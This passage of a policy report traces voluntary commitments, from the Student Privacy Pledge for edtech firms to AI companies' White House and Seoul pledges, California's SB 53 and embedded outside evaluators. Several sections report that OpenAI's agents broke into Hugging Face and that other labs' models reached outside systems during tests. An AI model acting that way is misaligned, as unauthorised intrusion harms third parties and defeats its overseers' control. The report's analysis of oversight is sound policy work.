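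Signatories promised not to sell student information or use it for behavioural advertising, which selects adverts by tracking what a person does online. They would use the data only for authorised educational purposes, limit how long they kept it, let parents see and correct their children's information, and give notice and a choice before changing their privacy policies. According to Inside Privacy, they also promised not to build a personal profile of a student, except for school purposes or with the permission of the parent or student.

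These promises applied even if the company had no contract with the school. If a teacher told pupils to download a free app made by a signatory, the company had to follow the same rules. The AFT standard is narrower, since it seems to leave out teachers who use Claude through individual accounts.

But the pledge required little that was new. Its sponsors said at the launch that the commitments described "ongoing industry practices" that met and went beyond federal requirements. The pledge's website later described them as a concise account of existing federal law and guidance (Future of Privacy Forum, *Student Privacy Pledge Signatories*). Google said it had not signed because it already had these commitments in place (9to5Google, 2015).

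On 12 January 2015 President Obama endorsed the pledge, which by then had 75 signatories, including Apple. He warned that his administration would make sure parents and schools knew which companies had not joined. Cavanagh and Molnar report in *After a Wait, Google Signs Pledge on Student-Data Privacy* that Google signed within days and said it did so to "reaffirm the commitments we've made directly to our customers". The timing suggests that Obama's warning mattered. Signing also required few changes from Google if it already followed the rules.

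The speech probably had a smaller effect on the total number of signatories, which was already rising quickly. The pledge went from 14 signatories to 75 in its first three months and reached 108 on 4 February, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Student Privacy Pledge Crosses Milestone with 100 Signatories* (2015). It had 200 by 12 November 2015 and more than 300 by autumn 2016. The website showed 498 in May 2025, just after the pledge closed.

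### The 2015 complaint about Google

FPF and the trade group called the pledge "binding and enforceable as soon as each company signs it". They meant that the FTC and state attorneys general could use deceptive-practices law against a signatory that broke it. The pledge gave schools and parents no contractual right to make a company keep its promises.

On 1 December 2015 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked the FTC to investigate Google. EFF accepted that Google did not use student data for targeted advertising on some of its sites. It objected to Google collecting data on pupils who used non-educational Google services, and to Chrome Sync, which copies a user's bookmarks, browsing history and other data to Google's servers. Fortune (2015) reported EFF's allegation that school laptops had Sync turned on by default, allowing Google to collect pupils' entire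 browsing history.

According to EdSurge (2015), Google replied that it was confident its tools complied with the pledge, and that Sync let pupils reach their accounts from any Chromebook in the school. On the day EFF filed, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) pointed out that school administrators, parents and pupils could all change the Sync setting, and that many schools relied on it because pupils shared laptops. FPF understood that Google did not use the data for behavioural advertising and that all other uses were aggregated and anonymous, and it therefore saw no breach of the pledge.

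FPF had an interest in this answer, because a finding against Google would have reflected badly on the pledge. Its point about shared laptops is still a reasonable defence of Sync, but a weaker answer to the complaint about non-educational services. In February 2016, in reply to questions from Senator Al Franken, Google said it might use data from services outside its core education products to improve and develop products. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether the pledge covered a pupil who watched YouTube through a school account. The AFT standard has a similar weakness because it excludes general-purpose products.

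A year after the complaint, the FTC had not acted. EFF credited the complaint with prompting Franken's inquiry and then a change, "or at least a clarification", of Google's policy. Google said publicly that it did not use the data to target adverts at school pupils, but continued to collect data on pupils who used its non-educational services while logged in to their school accounts. The FTC Act did not allow EFF to take the matter to court itself.

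### New Mexico's lawsuit

A state attorney general can sue without waiting for the FTC, and New Mexico's sued Google in February 2020. The New Mexico Attorney General's *Complaint* (2020) quoted six of the pledge's promises and alleged that Google had broken them by recording the websites pupils visited and the videos they watched. It also alleged that Google's signing of the pledge was a material misrepresentation under the state's Unfair Practices Act. The state asked for $5,000 per wilful violation and the destruction of the data.

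Google, which marketed the product to schools as free, argued that this claim failed partly because its conduct was not connected with any purchase by students or schools. A court ruling that accepted this argument could also weaken state claims about free AI products for teachers, at least under laws worded like New Mexico's.

In its *Order on Google's Motion to Dismiss and Motion for Judicial Notice* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico dismissed the state's claim under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act and then declined to exercise jurisdiction over the state-law claims, so it did not rule on the one about the pledge. It gave the state limited permission to amend and refile.

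Google's contract with schools was central to its defence against the federal claim. The Act requires a company to make reasonable efforts to get parents' consent, and the court accepted FTC guidance that a school may consent for parents or act as an intermediary. Under Google's contract, the school itself consented to the core services, such as Gmail and Docs, and agreed to get parents' consent before letting pupils under 18 use additional services, such as YouTube. A district that signs a vendor's contract can therefore take on duties its staff may not have noticed.

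The state appealed, and the two sides settled in December 2021. The settlement also resolved another case New Mexico had brought against Google and included $3.8 million for a children's education and online safety initiative, according to Axios' *Google settles children's privacy suits brought by New Mexico* (2021). The case ended without a ruling on whether Google had broken the pledge or whether breaking it violated the state's consumer law.

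### Whether other signatories complied

*Peeling Back the Student Privacy Pledge* (Pfeffer-Gillett, 2018) compared the privacy policies and terms of service of a sample of signatories with what they had pledged, and concluded that noncompliance "may be a significant and prevalent issue". This method could not show what the companies did with data on their own servers, so they may have behaved better or worse than their policies suggested. But anyone can read both the policies and the pledge, which makes conflicts between them about the easiest breaches to find. If such conflicts were common, nobody was checking signatories very closely.

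Pfeffer-Gillett noted that the pledge had no meaningful provisions for oversight or enforcement, and argued that the FTC was best placed to enforce it. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) could put a signatory under review, remove it from the list and refer it to regulators. The College Board, the nonprofit that runs the SAT admissions test, came under review because of concerns that its partners were passing on information they had received. It changed its policies to forbid this, and FPF restored its status, according to FPF's *The College Board's Student Privacy Pledge Status*. The threat of public removal can evidently influence an organisation that values its reputation with schools.

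The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) had less success with PowerSchool, whose software stores student records for school districts. FPF opened a review after PowerSchool confirmed that an intruder had stolen personal information about students and teachers. It removed the company from the pledge after "multiple attempts to obtain additional information", according to *FPF Removes PowerSchool from Student Privacy Pledge*. FPF also removed Illuminate Education and referred that company to the FTC and the attorneys general of California and New York. The press had already reported the PowerSchool breach when FPF opened its review, so the review did little to detect the problem.

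Critics also thought that a company could comply with the pledge and still collect a great deal of student data. The pledge protected "student personal information". This meant personally identifiable information, plus any other data that a company linked to it and both collected and kept on an individual level. In 2016 EFF praised the effort to create industry norms but argued that loopholes in the fine print kept the pledge from protecting student data. It said the definition of student personal information seemed to permit the collection of sensitive and potentially identifying data. The Future of Privacy Forum called EFF's analysis "confusing".

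FPF revised the pledge in 2020 to cover more kinds of data and require companies to build privacy and security into the design of their products. Ferrari (2021), writing for EFF, argued that the new pledge, like the old one, gave schools and families "false assurance" because of its loopholes.

### Why the pledge ended

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) retired the pledge on 25 April 2025. FPF explained in *Student Privacy Pledge* (2025) that more than 40 states had passed student privacy laws since 2014. These laws wrote many of the pledge's principles into statute, often went further, and applied to companies that had never signed. FPF also noted that schools and vendors had grown more concerned with data breaches, cybersecurity and AI. John Verdi, FPF's senior vice president for policy, said in Mollenkamp's *Edtech's 'Privacy Pledge' Is Going Away* (2025) that the pledge was not designed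 for the problems AI presents and that it made more sense to build rules for AI from scratch.

The codification left gaps. Clarence Okoh, a lawyer at Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology, told Mollenkamp that none of the recent state AI frameworks mentioned police using the technology to monitor and discipline students. The student-monitoring company GoGuardian said it would remove references to the pledge from its website but that the end of the pledge would not change its practices.

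According to FPF, signatories remain legally bound by the pledge for data they collected while they were members. This fits the FTC's objection to companies that change their privacy promises retroactively. But FPF asked companies to delete their references to the pledge and planned to keep its public list of signatories only until 31 July 2025. A parent who wants to rely on an old promise may now find it hard to show that the company made it.

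### How a second district adopts the first district's contract

When FPF closed the pledge, it recommended that companies use the Student Data Privacy Consortium's model contract. The consortium works with alliances of schools in each state. The current contract is version 2.1 of the Access 4 Learning Community's *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement*.

Suppose a district in Vermont wants to use a reading app. The district and the vendor fill in and sign the model contract, which makes the Vermont district the "originating" district. The vendor can also sign Exhibit E, a two-page form called a general offer of terms, which makes an open offer of the same terms to other districts. A second district can look up the signed agreement in the consortium's online registry, enter its own details on the form and sign. It then has the same privacy contract with the vendor as the first district.

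The vendor offers the first district's privacy terms once, and each later district accepts them by signing, so nobody has to negotiate them again. Later districts also accept any gaps or concessions in those terms. A small district gains a lot if a large one with good lawyers went first, and less if the first district accepted the vendor's draft without much thought.

The offer covers only the terms in the privacy agreement. Under the Access 4 Learning Community's version 2.0, the vendor and the second district settle price and other commercial terms between themselves. An earlier version also let them change the list of data the district would supply, to suit its needs. The vendor could withdraw the offer after a material change in privacy law or in its own products, and one form of the exhibit also allowed withdrawal three years after the vendor signed. Under ordinary contract law, withdrawing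 an offer stops new districts from accepting it but does not cancel contracts with districts that have already accepted.

State alliances adapt the model to their own laws, which limits the reuse of negotiated terms across states, so a vendor that sells nationally may still have to deal with many versions. Law Insider's *Common use of Background and Instructions Clause in Contracts* reproduces the introduction to the Texas version, which a council of school technology officers sponsors. School districts, statewide associations and the Texas Education Agency helped draft that version, and its general offer extends to other Texas districts.

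Wallis (2026) told Vermont legislators in February that districts and vendors had signed or subscribed to more than 275,000 of the standard agreements since 2016. A district needs a separate agreement for each vendor, so the number of districts must be much smaller. The total also includes copies made through general offers, so it does not show how many times anyone negotiated the terms.

### Reputation, reuse and enforcement

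The pledge spread because it gave companies an easy way to reassure customers. One signature covered every school, the signatory could display a logo, and a company that stayed out risked criticism from parents or even the president. Districts and vendors adopt the model contract because reusing it saves work for both. Many of the new state laws also require a contract before a district shares education records with a vendor, so some of the 275,000 agreements were probably signed because the district needed a contract and the consortium's was ready to use.

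If a vendor broke the pledge, a school could complain to FPF or a regulator and hope that one of them took up the case, whereas a district with a contract can bring its own claim even if the FTC has other priorities. But a right to inspect a vendor or demand deletion helps pupils only if somebody at the district uses it, and the number of signed agreements does not show how often this happens. Many small districts may lack the time. EFF described an administrator in rural Indiana who struggled to work out what Google's privacy policies meant for his school while also balancing teachers' need for resources, individual students' educational needs and parents' preferences about technology.

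The contract is harder to abolish than the pledge. FPF closed the pledge to every company on a single day, but each district's contract lasts until the district or the vendor ends it under the contract's terms.

The model contract could also help districts adopt the AFT standard. If Microsoft wrote the standard's protections into one district's model contract and signed the general offer, other districts in that state could adopt them by signing a form. The protections would have to be in the privacy agreement, because the general offer extends only that agreement's terms.

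## White House commitments and the companies' own safety policies

In July 2023 seven AI companies made safety promises to the White House that worked much like the Student Privacy Pledge. Anyone could read the promises, no customer could sue over them, and more companies joined later. Sixteen companies made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and six signed the White House accord of September 2026. Most leading developers have also published safety policies, which set their own rules for testing and safeguarding their most capable models. All these commitments are voluntary, but since January 2026 California has been able to sue a large developer that breaks its own policy.

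### The eight commitments of 2023

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. Elon Musk's xAI did not join in any of these rounds.

The White House's three-page *Voluntary AI Commitments* contains eight commitments. The table lists each one with the average score that *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave the 16 signatories.

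| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Test models by attacking them as a hostile user would, with help from outside experts | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | Work towards exchanging information on dangerous capabilities with governments and other companies | 53% |
| 3. Security of model weights | Protect unreleased weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from hackers and insiders | 17% or 23% |
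| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Reward people who find and report weaknesses | 34% |
| 5. Marking AI content | Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks | 92% |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish the capabilities, limits and test results of major new models | 64% |
| 7. Research on social risks | Study bias, advance privacy and protect children | 55% |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support AI work on problems such as climate change and cancer | 35% |

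Where the July 2023 commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to those beyond the industry's frontier, so a company that trailed its rivals could have released its best model yet without testing it. The September version lowered the threshold to the most powerful model the company itself had already produced. But the promises on red-teaming and reporting still cover public releases, not models that a company uses only internally.

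The signatories "intend" the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The Biden White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Congress has not passed such a law. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the companies' promises, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* still counts White House commitments among the building blocks of a future federal system. The commitments are therefore probably still in effect, though their text does not make clear whether a state law would end them.

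### How the signatories scored

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (about 76 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team blamed much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

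The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the early signatories' existing practices were closer to the commitments. If so, some of the highest-scoring companies may have earned points for things they would have done anyway.

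The weakest of the eight areas was the security of model weights, which is worrying because a thief with a model's weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The study gives two averages for this area because it scores Palantir inconsistently, but the area ranks last on either one. If Palantir scored zero, as in one passage, the average is 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. If Palantir scored 100 per cent, as in the detailed results, the average is 23 per cent.

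The highest score, 92 per cent for marking AI content, is inflated because many companies received full marks for not making models that produce sound or images. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 per cent, still the highest for any commitment.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only the sixth commitment required the companies to publish much, and a company might reasonably keep details of its security secret. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company had publicly met each security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

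A high score does not prove compliance either, because it rests on the company's own account. The researchers also scored generously where commitments were loosely worded. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers did reject some claims. Meta argued that publishing material about its models counted as sharing information, but they gave credit only for information beyond what was already public.

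The study recommended that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they had done about each part of it. Anthropic already had a web page matching its actions to its promises. Without such a report from a company, outsiders cannot tell whether it changed anything after signing.

### The Seoul commitments

Governments held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. According to Fortune (2024), a group of participants complained afterwards about the lack of formal rules and the companies' large role in shaping regulation. They wrote that "enforceable regulatory mandates" worked better than voluntary measures.

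The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced another set of voluntary commitments. Its 16 signatories were a much more international group than those on the White House list. Nine had signed both, and the others were xAI, Mistral of France, Zhipu of China, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

Each company promised to publish a safety policy by the following summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The policy had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Some companies already had relevant rules. Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Agree to Put Limits on Gen AI Systems* (2024) mentions OpenAI's "preparedness framework", then a test version, and Microsoft's Responsible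 AI Standard.

Most of the original signatories published a safety policy or a draft of one by about the deadline. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with safety policies, including ten of the original 16 signatories. The ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, although xAI had published only a draft. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were not on the list.

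Publishing a policy was easier than keeping the commitment to stop. Each company set its own thresholds and could change them later, so its own policy determined how strict that commitment was.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

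The argument for this condition is that a pause by one company does little good if its rivals carry on. The company that pauses may lose the money and influence it needs to do safety research, and an unconditional pledge could leave the most dangerous models to the companies least concerned about their risks.

But the condition also releases Anthropic when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic would also be judging its own lead. The newsletter Transformer titled its 2026 article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. The new condition is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for a company with close competitors.

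Anthropic changed its policy openly, and no customer had a contractual right to the pause, so there was probably little anyone could do legally.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since become the most prominent advocate of slowing, or "pacing", the development of the most capable ("frontier") models across the industry. A joint slowdown would address the worry about rivals, but antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination.

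### The White House accord of September 2026

The accord followed a series of security incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Trump signed the accord on 29 September with Amodei of Anthropic, Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier sets of commitments, did not sign the accord.

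The companies agreed to four layers of control. The accord set no dates, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that administration officials met the signatories on 3 December and announced some dates.

| Layer | What the company does | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitors models in training and in use for dangerous capabilities, and keeps them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
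| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Independently assesses whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receives the reports and oversees repairs | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer fills a gap in the 2023 commitments because it covers models in training, before any public release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) notes that an unreleased model was partly responsible for OpenAI's recent hacks.

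How firmly the accord commits its signatories depends partly on its wording. Infosecurity Magazine and the National Law Review both describe the four layers as things that companies "should" do, which sounds like advice. But a closing passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) is closer to a promise, stating that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. A regulator trying to hold a signatory to the accord would quote that passage, and the company's lawyers would probably reply that "robust" controls could mean almost anything.

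As the National Law Review points out, the accord does not set the auditor's qualifications, define independence, specify the tests or require anyone to publish the results. It also doesn't say what the board committee must do if the auditor finds a serious problem. There is no penalty for failing to comply, and no federal agency supervises the companies.

Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, but none of the four layers lets one company inspect another. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center as arguing that only legal liability,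 regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

The December dates made the accord easier to check. From 1 January 2027, a journalist or senator can ask each company to name its auditor, and a false answer could count as deceptive. The dates are still rather soft, because the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year but not to complete an audit, and they only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January.

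All six signatories took part in the December meeting, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it now owns. At least one company has also let in outside evaluators since the accord. The results announced on 3 December were otherwise joint plans, and CNA did not report that any individual company had hired its auditor or convened its committee. The first deadline was still four weeks away, so this did not yet breach any commitment.

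The Super Intelligence Force, an interagency body that Trump created on 4 October, is following the companies' progress. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the body had adopted a charter by mid-October. It has 120 days from its creation to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due at about the same time as the accord's last deadline.

### Testing agreements with the government

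A company can also sign an agreement that lets the government test particular models. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the memoranda set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after their release. The institute would then study the models' capabilities and risks and suggest safety improvements.

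These agreements fall between a pledge and an ordinary contract. They have two named parties and a specific subject, and each side gives something of value. Whether they are binding depends on their terms, as was true of Pennzoil's memorandum with Getty Oil's shareholders. NIST presented them as a basis for collaboration and mentioned no remedy if a company withheld a model. Even if they are enforceable, a government that wants the company's cooperation on its next model would have good reason not to sue.

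The memoranda made it easier to tell which companies were keeping their earlier promise to share information with the government. In the study of the 2023 commitments, only Anthropic and OpenAI scored for sharing such information, and they scored because of the memoranda. Every signatory of the commitments belonged to a consortium that the institute had set up, but the study found no evidence that members used it to give the government non-public information.

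A broader arrangement followed in 2026. In June Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models, and in early August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to the resulting framework at the White House. A developer can submit a model to the government for up to 30 days before release. According to Nolan, reports suggested that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk. It appears to exclude models whose weights anyone can download. A source familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

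The administration decided not to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, criticized the process as a "de facto licensing regime". They disagree about how much regulation is desirable, but secrecy is a problem for both, because customers cannot tell whether a developer followed unpublished rules and small developers cannot tell whether they need to take part.

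The review may still catch dangers that a company missed, because the government has classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. The review may also restrict how the company's own staff use the model during the 30 days. But since the process is voluntary, a developer in a hurry can decline to submit its model.

### SB 53 and breaches of a company's own policy

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety policy, which the act calls a frontier AI framework. If a developer breaks its own policy, the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

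Suppose a developer's policy requires an outside test for dangerous cyber capabilities before each major release, and the developer skips the test to launch on time. Under SB 53, the attorney general only has to prove that the developer skipped a test its policy required. A customer would have to prove a financial loss, and the FTC would have to prove a misleading statement.

The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk or follows its policy, though it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Developers must report certain serious safety incidents to the state. This helps enforcement, since a regulator might otherwise never learn about a failure inside the company.

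SB 53 makes it risky for a developer to depart quietly from its policy, but the developer can still lawfully weaken the policy itself. It does not need the state's permission, though it must publish a material change within 30 days and give its reasons. In the example, the company could remove the requirement for an outside test and then launch the model without one. Anthropic could likewise drop its pledge to pause without violating the act, as long as it published the new policy and explained the change.

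The penalty is also small for companies of this size. Bad publicity and the attorney general's access to internal documents during a lawsuit would probably worry them more. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, so enforcement depends on one office, as it does with a settlement.

Duball, citing Wired, reports that a class action over the Hugging Face incident accuses OpenAI of violating California's law on computer access and fraud. The plaintiffs also rely on the frontier AI act to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If a court accepts that argument, the act could affect cases in which nobody seeks the penalty it sets.

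### The FTC inquiry

The FTC inquiry confirmed on 30 September concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expected the agency to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. When Wang and colleagues studied the 2023 commitments, they had to give a company no credit if it published nothing about its security. The FTC can demand those records, so its inquiry could uncover evidence that was unavailable to the study.

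The inquiry might also show whether companies' internal decisions matched their public statements about testing. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face incident. According to company emails used in the report, executives asked for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. To prove deception, a regulator would also need to identify a public statement that was misleading given these events.

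The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, leads the inquiry and is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which works with the same companies on the accord. These roles could conflict, but they may also reinforce each other, since Baker Botts reports that the force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. Ferguson has promised to enforce existing law strictly, but has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win new regulations that shut out competitors.

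Trump seemed to have agencies other than the FTC in mind when he presented the accord. Asked about misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

### What voluntary commitments do well

Governments can obtain a voluntary commitment much faster than a law. Trump and the six companies signed the accord on the day they met, while Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made an earlier House AI task force's proposals obsolete. The 2023 commitments were in place almost two and a half years before SB 53 took effect. Companies may take longer to act on a commitment than to sign it, but the accord's first deadline is three months after the signing, which is still sooner than most legislatures could act.

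A company can also revise its commitments as it learns more about its models. The National Law Review suggests that a requirement to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. A developer that discovers a better test can put it in its safety policy without waiting for a regulator. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and use the same approach in several countries, although their study found the 2023 commitments too vague to be a good example.

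Companies may also promise more when they do not expect a lawsuit. Anthropic's original pledge to pause is probably the best example. Few companies would sign a contract that allowed a customer to halt their research, because a dispute could be enormously expensive. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its products. By making a public pledge instead, the company could set itself a demanding standard without giving an opponent control over its development, and employees and journalists could still criticise it for falling short.

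SB 53 makes such ambitious promises riskier because the attorney general can now hold a large developer to its own policy. Anthropic dropped its pledge eight weeks after the law took effect. Semafor linked the change to competition, not the new law, but the law gives any developer's lawyers a reason to remove promises the company might not be able to keep.

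## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving such evaluators roughly the access an employee has. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that OpenAI would do so too. In October, Anthropic let in a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, but on narrower terms than Altman had promised.

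The terms of an evaluator's contract matter to anyone who wants to enforce a safety promise, because outsiders rarely see what a company does on its own machines. An evaluator can help a regulator or customer detect a broken promise only if the contract lets the evaluator see the relevant evidence and publish the findings.

### The September pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would do so whether or not others followed. The evaluators would check that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models behave as their developers intend, both during and after training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside a bank.

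According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the essay proposed that evaluators have desks, entry badges, company computers and permissions similar to those of internal risk teams. They would be able to speak directly to employees and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from a report, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable.

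Altman's version was much shorter. He called evaluators with "employee-like access" a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same", according to The Guardian's *We must slow the pace*. He promised to share more details soon.

Both companies had already used outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside teams had tested early versions of its models since GPT-4, and had examined GPT-5 for skills such as hacking and working independently for long stretches. The evaluators Amodei described would also study the company's own conduct, so they might notice if it skipped a test that its safety policy required.

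OpenAI had also let investigators in after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit were first given two days on site, and two further invitations brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged in their report had much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Much of what the public knows about the incident still comes from this investigation, but with a longer stay the investigators could have read more of the evidence themselves.

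### The dispute over publication

The right to publish was the main obstacle to turning the pledges into contracts. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work, which would surely have made other employees less willing to speak frankly. Another would have barred evaluators from working at two companies at once.

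Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, although it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose that it had made major redactions.

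Some of the disagreement is hard to avoid because the way a company trains its models may be both its most valuable secret and what an evaluator needs to explain why a model is risky. A rule that protects all confidential information could therefore remove the most important evidence from a report. Reuters saw a contract from the companies' existing work with evaluators that barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

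### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic's talks moved quickly after that, and on 15 October its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

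Excluding model architecture departs from the idea of giving evaluators an ordinary employee's access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worried about leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic said it would generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when an assessment required them. METR's team must also not share what it learns with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

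Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction went too far, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text. If METR found that Anthropic had released a model before finishing a promised test, Anthropic could perhaps redact technical details of the test, but under the announced terms it could not remove the finding.

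Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have much weaker rights than METR. The company is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. METR is in the highest tier, which adds access similar to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also an evaluator, and Anthropic was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

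The September pledge describes METR's position fairly well but not SecureBio's. Anthropic can stop a first-tier evaluator from publishing at all, so readers of an Anthropic report that an outside body has reviewed need to know which tier the reviewer belongs to.

### OpenAI's agreements with four organisations

OpenAI's first four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, quoted the terms at length. OpenAI said the first phase would focus on models in training and in internal use, and that access would depend on what each assessment needed.

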